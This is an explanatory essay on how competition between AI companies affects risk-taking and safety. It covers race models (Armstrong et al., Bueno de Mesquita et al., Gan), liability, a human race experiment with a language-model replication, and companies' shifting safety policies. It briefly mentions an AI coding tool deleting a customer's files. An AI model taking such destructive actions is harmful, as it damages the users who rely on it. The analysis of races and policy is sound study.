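Meta's rebuilding of its AI effort in 2025 looks like the kind of gamble a company takes when it is behind. Meta was well behind the leaders when it bought nearly half of Scale AI and offered researchers huge pay packages, and Zuckerberg openly accepted that much of its AI spending might be wasted.

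However, hiring better researchers and buying more chips should raise the average quality of Meta's models as well as make the outcome less certain, so a company with no interest in taking risks might do the same. The models of variance specifically predict that a laggard will accept a worse average in return for a chance to leap ahead. Zuckerberg explained the hiring by pointing to the need for a small, talented team and to Meta's billions of users, not to an unusual technical method. The rebuilding is therefore better evidence of how much Meta was willing to spend than of a preference for risky research.

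Some start-ups stake everything on one approach. Ineffable Intelligence may be one of them, since its founder, David Silver, made his name with game-playing systems that learn by trial and error. But a small company may back one idea simply because it can't afford two, whereas Google can pay for several and drop those that fail. Investors can also spread their money over many start-ups, so a failure that would ruin a founder may be a small loss to them.

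Most of the leaders use similar methods. They all sell large language models based on the transformer and spend heavily on computing power to train them. A race for a single prize should push at least the laggards to try something else, so this similarity needs explaining.

Cabral's model suggests one reason that companies that are behind still use the transformer, which is that it may be far more promising than any other design. Copying is also cheaper than trying something new. Researchers change employers, and distillation lets followers learn from a leader's model, while an untested design might need a training run costing over $100 million before anyone knows whether it works.

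A laggard may also avoid risk if second place pays well. Suppose the laggard in the first example would earn $100 billion for winning and $70 billion for losing with a score of at least 95. The safe project is then worth about $70.6 billion on average and the risky one about $66.5 billion. The laggard should choose the safe project, because it now has a lot to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI both have large and growing revenues, and neither would want to risk them on a method that might leave it without a competitive model for a year.

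Companies may also be taking risks that outsiders can't see. Two models based on the transformer can differ greatly in their training data and methods, which companies now seldom publish. The best evidence would be the share of its computing power that each developer gives to methods its rivals aren't using, and whether that share rises when the developer falls behind, but no frontier developer releases this figure.

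### When risky research is good for everyone else

A wide range of results benefits people who can use the best one and ignore the rest. In the contest among five equal companies, the best model scores 101.2 on average if each company's score has a standard deviation of 1, and 103.5 if the standard deviation is 3. The average company scores no higher in the second case, and its investors may be disappointed, but customers are better off if competition lets them buy the best model at a reasonable price.

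Variety makes this benefit larger. If ten start-ups each have a 10 percent chance of success and all rely on the same idea, the chance that any of them succeeds is still only 10 percent. If they rely on ten unrelated ideas, the chance is 65 percent, although nine of the ten will probably lose their investors' money. This is why Dasgupta and Maskin say that running several projects on the same problem at once need not be wasteful. Their complaint that companies take too much risk applies only beyond the point at which extra risk costs more than it adds to the best result. If research managers are as timid as the students Carson and colleagues studied, a very large prize might bring them closer to that point rather than push them past it.

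This reasoning assumes that a failure hurts only the people who chose to fund the research. An unsuccessful training method wastes chips, electricity and a few researchers' time, and the company can discard the model. But if the failure is a model that harms people outside the company, the worst result matters as well as the best.

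## How a prize for being first weakens safety

A company can also try to finish first by spending less time and computing power on making its AI system safe. If the system does great harm, its competitors and people outside the race suffer too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this choice. It appeared in a journal in 2016, and researchers later developed several models in response.

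### Giving up safety to get ahead

Armstrong and colleagues model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability level, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus safety is highest builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

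A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins. Enmity works just like the prize gap, so it needn't involve dislike. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has a high e. Google, which owns part of Anthropic, should have a lower e towards Anthropic than Meta does.

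Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. If a team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, where s is the level of safety, because nobody gets anything unless the AI works. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its risk of disaster is now 1 percentage point higher. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain from a better chance of winning no longer exceeds the loss from the added risk, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1.

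Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
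| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely. The risk falls when differences in capability matter more (a higher μ), because a team then gains less by skipping precautions.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can choose the highest safety level at which the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking it. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, which means a team gets half the value of winning if its rival succeeds. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, and its AI would have less than a 30 percent chance of success. If the runner-up lets the leader win instead, it has a 60 percent chance of getting half the value, for an expected payoff of 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead has to lower its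 safety level to 0.2 to get the same result. This would be a dangerous situation for AI companies now, since the two best public models are level on Epoch AI's index.

More teams make disaster more likely, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make it less likely, because the weaker teams take the risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

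The finding about information depends on whether luck helps decide the winner. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out that rivals who learn about one another may compete less if they discover they are far apart, or cut corners if they discover they are close. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, so a close contest is extremely dangerous. When luck also plays a part, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. They also find that the race is more dangerous if the losers' systems can cause a disaster too, which seems likely for AI, because companies in second and third place also release their models.

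### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its budget into speed. For example, if a company with 100,000 chips were split into five companies with 20,000 each, each would have a reason to use a larger share of its chips for research that makes models stronger. AGI would then arrive sooner and be more likely to end in catastrophe.

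Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can expect to gain by reaching AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies still race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

Suppose a company would gain $200 billion by reaching AGI first if all goes well, and would lose everything it owns, worth $1 trillion, in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, the company can expect to lose $40 billion by building AGI, so it wouldn't build it if it had no rivals. Now suppose a rival will build AGI regardless. The company can expect to lose $200 billion if it stays out, because a catastrophe would ruin it anyway. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it can expect to lose $120 billion. Even if racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 25 percent, the company should join, because its expected loss would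 be $175 billion, still less than if it stayed out. Both companies therefore race, although they would be better off if neither did.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the same problem in a race between two sides that can each choose when to deploy AGI. The risk of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect a side's choice between going first and waiting, because a catastrophe harms that side just as much if its rival causes it.

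This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while spending billions on the systems that might cause it. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, Bueno de Mesquita adds that a company may support regulation for selfish reasons. A rule for the whole industry lets the company slow down without falling behind its competitors. But a company that didn't believe its own warnings, or that wanted rules its smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow, might say the same things in public.

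In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the number of companies is below a critical number, extra resources can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because companies spend part of them on safety. Above that number, extra resources raise the risk. A limit on chips could therefore make a contest between two companies more dangerous and a contest among ten safer. The researchers don't estimate the critical number for AI, so we can't use the model to determine whether the contest in late 2026 is above or below it.

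### How much danger a company will accept to save a month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the rush to develop AI comes from competition for the prize. The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to research that makes its models more capable. It always uses 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

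A catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all the companies. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 12 percent over a year, which means about an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. At full speed, half of the danger comes from using a powerful system and half from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet.

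Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64 percent. A slower company knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends more months there. Delay therefore helps only if the extra knowledge lowers the risk by more than the extra exposure raises it.

Gan's main result is that a racing company will accept another month of delay only if

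V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| V | How much the total hazard falls if every company takes one more month | 8.3% at racing speed |
| N | Number of companies | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later | 0.25% |
| κ | How strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning | 0.075 |
| π | The prize as a share of everything the companies will own at the end | 0.5 |

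Gan uses a contest success function based on arrival dates, in which each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by the same factor. With κ = 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies the odds by 2.5. A company a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, so the slower companies still have a fair chance.

The formula is easier to follow in dollars. Suppose each of the three companies will be worth $1 trillion at the end if there is no catastrophe, and the winner will get another $3 trillion. Each can then expect to have $2 trillion. One of them considers taking an extra month when the other two won't:

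- Everything it expects comes a month later, which costs it 0.25 percent of $2 trillion, or $5 billion.
- Its chance of winning the $3 trillion falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it $50 billion.

The delay is worth $55 billion to the company only if it lowers the hazard by 2.75 percent. Because the company creates a third of the hazard, its delay lowers the hazard by only a third as much as a delay by all three companies would. A delay by all three would therefore have to lower the hazard by three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

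The same delay would also make the other two companies safer, which would be worth $55 billion to each of them. The company leaves that $110 billion out of its decision because the benefit goes to others. The danger that one developer's speed creates for others is called the hazard externality.

If a common rule makes all three companies wait a month, nobody's odds of winning change, so each loses only $5 billion and benefits from the full drop in the hazard. They should agree to wait whenever V is at least 0.25 percent. Without the rule, a company in the race would wait only if V were at least 33 times as large.

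When the three companies race, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If all three delayed another month, it would fall to about 73 percent, but none of them is willing to take the extra month.

### What the baseline numbers give

Gan calculates how much research the companies would do under different conditions:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
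|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In the second row, the companies still decide separately, but a lottery decides which one gets the prize. They move far more slowly, although each still ignores the harm it might do to the other two.

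Such tiny research shares are possible because Gan assumes that each company's computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does, so after 69 months it has about 2,900 times as much as at the start. Investors seem unlikely to pay for all those chips if companies have almost stopped improving their models. The common rule with a 12-month limit is a more realistic comparison, and it lowers the risk much less.

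In the model, a larger prize makes catastrophe much more likely. If the prize makes up a quarter of what the companies will own at the end instead of half, they use only 8 percent of their computing power for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. If it makes up three quarters, they use 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the probability rises to 81 percent.

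Companies also race harder when there are more of them. V must be at least 5.0 percent for two companies to accept another month, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. With two companies, 11 percent of their computing power goes to research and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent, while with four those figures rise to 95 percent and 81 percent.

Those figures assume that an extra company adds no danger if everyone keeps working at the same pace. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each new company brings its own danger. Each company may then do less research as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one company to five.

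Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach similar conclusions about the number of companies. Gan asks what happens when a new company brings its own chips, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues ask what happens when a fixed supply is divided among more companies. Both happen in reality. SpaceX built its own large data centres, but it also bids for chips that other developers would have bought.

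### Publishing findings and slowing down alone

If every company publishes its capabilities research as soon as it has a result, they all work from the same knowledge and none can get ahead, so there is no contest to win. The hazard externality disappears too. When one of three companies does more research, it brings everyone's arrival forward and adds to the danger, each by a third as much as if all three had done so. It therefore weighs speed against danger in the same proportion as the whole industry would, and Gan finds that the companies slow down to the pace of the common rule.

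Free copying also reduced firms' effort in Doraszelski's example. Reduced effort is a loss in an ordinary industry but can be beneficial when the work is dangerous.

Companies fall far short of this ideal because they publish late and keep some research private. Their findings also reach foreign competitors, which Gan leaves out. With κ = 0.075, even a four-month head start, about the lag between the best models and the best open ones, multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 1.35. Publishing the trained models could also increase the danger if more people misuse them, a risk Gan's model doesn't include.

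Gan also calculates that if one company alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. A milder limit is about as ineffective when only one company adopts it. If one company limits itself to 10 percent, the probability falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do so.

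When one company shows restraint, its rivals don't always slow down. Gan finds that their response to a small change depends on how large the prize is compared with what each company will own even if it loses. With three companies, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times that amount and speed up if it is less. In Gan's baseline, it is exactly three times. UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account, in which competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit itself to caution. That may be true in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but in Gan's model most of the danger remains even if one company makes a large sacrifice.

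Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord covers safety but doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from getting ahead.

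The accord could still lower the risk if it makes companies do more safety work. Suppose they raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5 to 25 percent. In Gan's model, they respond by racing harder, and the share they use for research rises from 50 to 75 percent, which is all the computing power that remains. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also controls the pace. Companies also go faster if each hour of safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

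A fall from 75 to 54 percent would still be well worth having, and the model leaves out other things auditors might do. For example, an outside evaluator who found a dangerous fault could persuade a board to delay a release, even if the accord didn't require it.

### How far to trust Gan's figures

Most of the starting numbers are assumed rather than measured. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example also includes an estimate that strict safety regulation would lower the 75 percent to 40, which Gan uses to calculate how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Gan reports using Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and checking the output.

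Gan then assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, and chooses κ to match. The model therefore can't test whether the contest makes companies race, because the contest's strength is set to produce the assumed speed. But if companies are as patient as Gan assumes, believe that catastrophe is 75 percent likely and still spend half their computing power on capability research, then impatience and the hazard externality can't explain that choice, because together they account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent.

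Half is a plausible share. At least 66 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude, although that includes safety work.

But companies might be less patient. Gan's discount rate comes to 3 percent a year, which is very low for such a risky industry. At 18 percent a year, r would be 1.5 percent a month, and impatience and the hazard externality together would account for 4.5 of the 8.3 percent, leaving only 3.8 to come from the contest.

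The companies might also not believe the danger is so great. If they think the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, they have enough reason to race at Gan's assumed speed without any prize for being first. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but these are for catastrophe in general, and Gan reasonably argues that the figure should be higher if a very fast takeoff happens. Still, speed alone can't show whether companies are hurrying because they think AI is fairly safe or because they are afraid of losing.

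The share of the added risk attributed to the contest also depends on which cause is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the probability falls to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's share varies this much because the causes multiply each other's effects. In the dollar example, the contest and impatience together made a month worth 2.75 percent to the company, and the externality tripled the hurdle to about 8.3 percent.

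| | 75% danger at full speed | 25% danger at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe under the common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Gap explained by the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Gap explained by the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The average is a convenient compromise, but a government can't use it to predict what a policy would achieve. On the baseline figures, a policy that only removes the reward for speed would close 91 percent of the gap. It would close only 39 percent if the government had already made each company pay for the danger it creates for the others.

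The benefit of delay depends heavily on how fast people learn to make AI safe. If they learned nothing from the extra time, delay would only add months of exposure, and even companies acting together wouldn't slow down. When takeoff is so fast that it lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, each month is so dangerous that hurrying greatly reduces exposure, and no value of κ makes companies choose 50 percent research. If Gan instead keeps κ at 0.075, companies race at the maximum of 95 percent.

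Two omissions limit what Gan's model can show about safety. First, companies can't choose how much safety research to do, so the result is about speed, while Armstrong and colleagues study the decision to neglect precautions. Second, companies earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. If they did, slowing down might cost them less, because chips taken away from research could serve paying customers, or it might cost them more, because customers can leave for whoever has the newest model. Gan can't let companies choose how much safety research to do without also including customers, because a company with no revenue to lose would move all the computing power meant for customers into safety research.

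The companies in Gan's model also choose one pace at the start and keep to it. When companies can watch each other and respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a high enough risk can rule out endless racing.

### When competition could favour safety

All these models assume that a catastrophe hurts every team, whoever causes it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points this out about Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which every team gets nothing after a disaster. If a disaster ruined only the team that caused it, its rivals would benefit, and each team would have a reason to be careful so that it could outlast the others.

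In the model with two teams, enmity of 1, μ = 1 and no information about capability, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a disaster instead destroys only the winner and the other team then gets its turn, each team chooses about 0.78, because a careless win is worth less and second place is worth something. The winner's chance of causing a disaster falls from 50 to 22 percent, although the race is as competitive as before.

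Many ordinary accidents are closer to this version. If a company's coding tool deletes a customer's files, it loses the customer and a competitor may gain one. Fernández Domingos and Han also made the danger private in their race experiment, which they name as a limitation because many real safety failures harm other people.

Liability could turn some of that shared harm into a private cost. If each of the three companies in Gan's model had to compensate the other two for the danger it created, it would take all of that danger into account, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent even with the contest at full strength. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* likewise finds that a large enough private liability would make waiting worthwhile.

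But a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion could cause $5 trillion of damage, liability gives it reason to consider at most a fifth of the harm, and if the catastrophe is as bad as the one in Gan's model, nobody will be left to sue. Liability also has little effect on managers who think losing the race would ruin them anyway. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), industry leaders already describe the pursuit of AGI in existential terms. Liability should work best for large but survivable accidents, such as a cyberattack that costs $10 billion, and it could help with worse ones if the same precautions prevent both.

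Customers can also reward safety when it makes the product better. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' model, objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. If an extra month of testing costs a company $2 billion in delayed sales but wins it $3 billion from banks and hospitals that want a reliable model, the company will do the testing even if no rule requires it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, some safety would then add to a team's score instead of lowering it.

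This works only for faults that customers can notice and that hurt them. A bank can try a model for a month and find out whether it makes mistakes with accounts, but not whether it would help a stranger design a weapon, and the bank wouldn't pay much more for a model that refused. A company that competes on reliability might move its safety researchers from the rare, terrible failures to the common ones that lose it customers.

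## How people and companies behave in such races

Models of a race usually assume that contestants work out their best choice and make it, but real people may panic, copy one another or misjudge the odds. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published an experiment in which people ran imaginary technology companies and chose how carefully to develop their products.

### A race between two players

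Fernández Domingos and Han paired strangers online. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They could see each other's earlier moves and progress. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

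Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. Each pair played with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, and a player's risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

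Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player could then expect to earn this many points:

| Player's Unsafe moves | Result | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tie | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One | Win | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| All nine | Win | 109 | 49 | 12 |

One Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who never makes one, and it carries little risk even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. But if the rival responds with an Unsafe move, the two are tied again and both have taken a risk.

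Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a person's general attitude to risk would affect how they raced. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at the 60 percent maximum and 56.4 percent at the 90 percent maximum. Before the race, each player had also picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70, and that choice didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

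The researchers added the group with the 10 percent maximum later, and its players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a direct comparison. However, 69 percent of the players in this group came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two groups. The difference is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for nationality, age, sex and the influence of paired players on each other.

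That analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. Its clearest pattern is that players chose Unsafe more often if their rival had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed, so it needs more caution than a confirmed prediction. A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move had about a 65 percent chance after an Unsafe one. But some pairs may have contained two reckless people, which could produce the same pattern. The analysis that the researchers had planned in advance allows some pairs to be more reckless than others. In that analysis, the 65 percent falls to about 57 percent, and the difference between players' choices after Safe and Unsafe moves narrowly misses statistical significance.

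Fernández Domingos and Han have weaker evidence for an effect of falling behind, although they put it in their paper's title. Of the four main statistical models that include the gap between the players, only one shows a significant effect of that gap, and only after a round in which both players chose Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, being behind was, if anything, associated with slightly fewer Unsafe choices.

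A player who is behind may also choose Unsafe out of calculation rather than fear. An Unsafe move earns 1.4 more points than a Safe one whatever the rival does, and a loser never suffers a setback. A player who is sure to lose therefore earns the most points by always choosing Unsafe.

Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so we can't tell whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. To test this, researchers would need a comparison group that developed the same technology, with the same risks, but without a rival.

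### What a private setback leaves out

A reckless player in this game risks only their own winnings. The experiment can therefore show whether people match a rival's risky move when they bear the risk themselves, but not how they treat a danger to other people.

It isn't clear how the results would change if others shared the harm. A company that cared only about its own profit would be less careful if part of the damage fell on others (the hazard externality). But many people who would gamble their own money would hesitate to gamble a stranger's, so players might have been more careful if a setback had also cost a bystander £2.

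The rule that losers never suffer a setback makes the game even less like AI, where an unsafe system could harm the company that comes second, and other people too. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90 percent, a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe does best to lose deliberately by half a step, choosing Unsafe eight times and Safe once. This earns a certain 16.6 points, compared with an average of 6.8 for a tie.

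The setback also came after the last round, so players had no chance to learn from it. Companies sometimes have a smaller accident first and can change course.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano. Google's three models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

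The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. These are the Unsafe rates for the five OpenAI and Google models, with the human rates for comparison:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
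| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Google's models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while people's choices barely changed between 60 and 90 percent risk. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

Fernández Domingos and Han built a game theory model in which players copy successful strategies. At its main setting, the model predicts that players choose Unsafe 99 percent of the time when the maximum is 10 percent, 98 percent when it is 60 percent and 2 percent when it is 90 percent. People behaved very differently. The researchers could match people's actual choices only by assuming that a strategy's payoff has hardly any effect on whether others copy it.

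A model can have the same average as people and still play very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted every human and AI player's first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but every game Claude Opus 5 played followed one of two, and 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's followed one of three. The best predictor of a player's next move was the rival's last move for people, the gap between the players for GPT-5 nano, and the maximum risk for two of Google's models.

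The wording of the instructions often mattered more than the race. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive, in six versions ranging from very cautious to very daring. Switching from the most cautious version to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The description works more like an order than a personality, so this doesn't mean that models have a stronger attitude to risk than people do.

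GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, so risk-taking did not rise steadily with the number of rivals. Because the payoffs also change with the number of players, this is only a weak test of the theory that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

The models may not have understood the game very well. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, Qwen's choices depended on the story told around the game if P meant Safe, but not if Q did. Experiments with language models are therefore a poor substitute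 for experiments with people, and an even worse guide to the people who run AI companies.

### Shorter tests and conditional promises

Researchers cannot assign real companies to race or not to race, so to judge whether competition caused a decision, they have to rely on the decision's timing, the company's stated reasons and what else was happening at the time.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to check new models for dangers, down from months. One person who tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said testers had six months. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

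Competition and more efficient testing could both explain why companies spend less time testing new models. Automated tests can do in an hour what once took a team a week, and a model that differs little from the last one needs less new testing. But automated tests mostly look for known problems, and people need time to find new ones. Competition is the more natural explanation for a deadline of less than a week, because a company with no rivals could have used the time saved to run more tests.

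OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to employee use to public release, and that the new requirements slow releases. This is some evidence that the trend of 2025 has reversed, but it comes from the company itself and doesn't show how many days outside testers get. That same month, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models within ten days of one another.

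The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also says that the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

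OpenAI's clause allowing it to relax its limits after a rival's careless release is a milder version of the laboratory game strategy of starting with Safe and then copying the rival's last move. The clause can be reasonable, because a strict limit on OpenAI's own model prevents less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model. But if every company has such a clause, one careless release lets all the others relax. A company might also relax first if it expects a rival to do so.

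OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause, since it would have had to say so publicly, and the changes it announced in 2026 made its rules stricter. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in August it was rewriting the whole framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its models. Both law and competition shape these documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on how the company detects and reports a "critical safety incident", a term defined in California's law on frontier AI.

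Anthropic made a larger change. In its old policy, it promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Semafor reported at the time that under the version that took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new rule follows the logic of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. In November 2026, when Anthropic's best public model and OpenAI's were about level, Anthropic would have had little reason to pause under the rule.

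This is the clearest case of competition weakening a promise, because the exception depends on how far ahead Anthropic is. Jared Kaplan's view that stopping alone would help nobody is further evidence of this effect. His view depends on the race even if one calls it a plain judgement of risk, because a pause does little good if another company builds the same system a month later. In Gan's model, one company's restraint lowers the danger even when its rivals race on, which suggests that Kaplan overstated the point.

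The law may have contributed too. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and has forbidden them to mislead people about whether they do. A company that doubted it would keep an unconditional promise therefore had a new reason to withdraw it. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for Anthropic, so it would probably worry more about the damage a lawsuit would do to its reputation.

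Anthropic has kept to this position since then. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but other steps to slow development must apply to the whole industry. He also thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. That is plausible, because a company selling shares has reason not to dwell on how much profit it might give up.

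### Pauses after break-ins

In the second half of 2026, both companies stopped some of their work:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to prepare its latest models for release | About two weeks, announced on August 18 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, announced on August 31 |
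| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in September |

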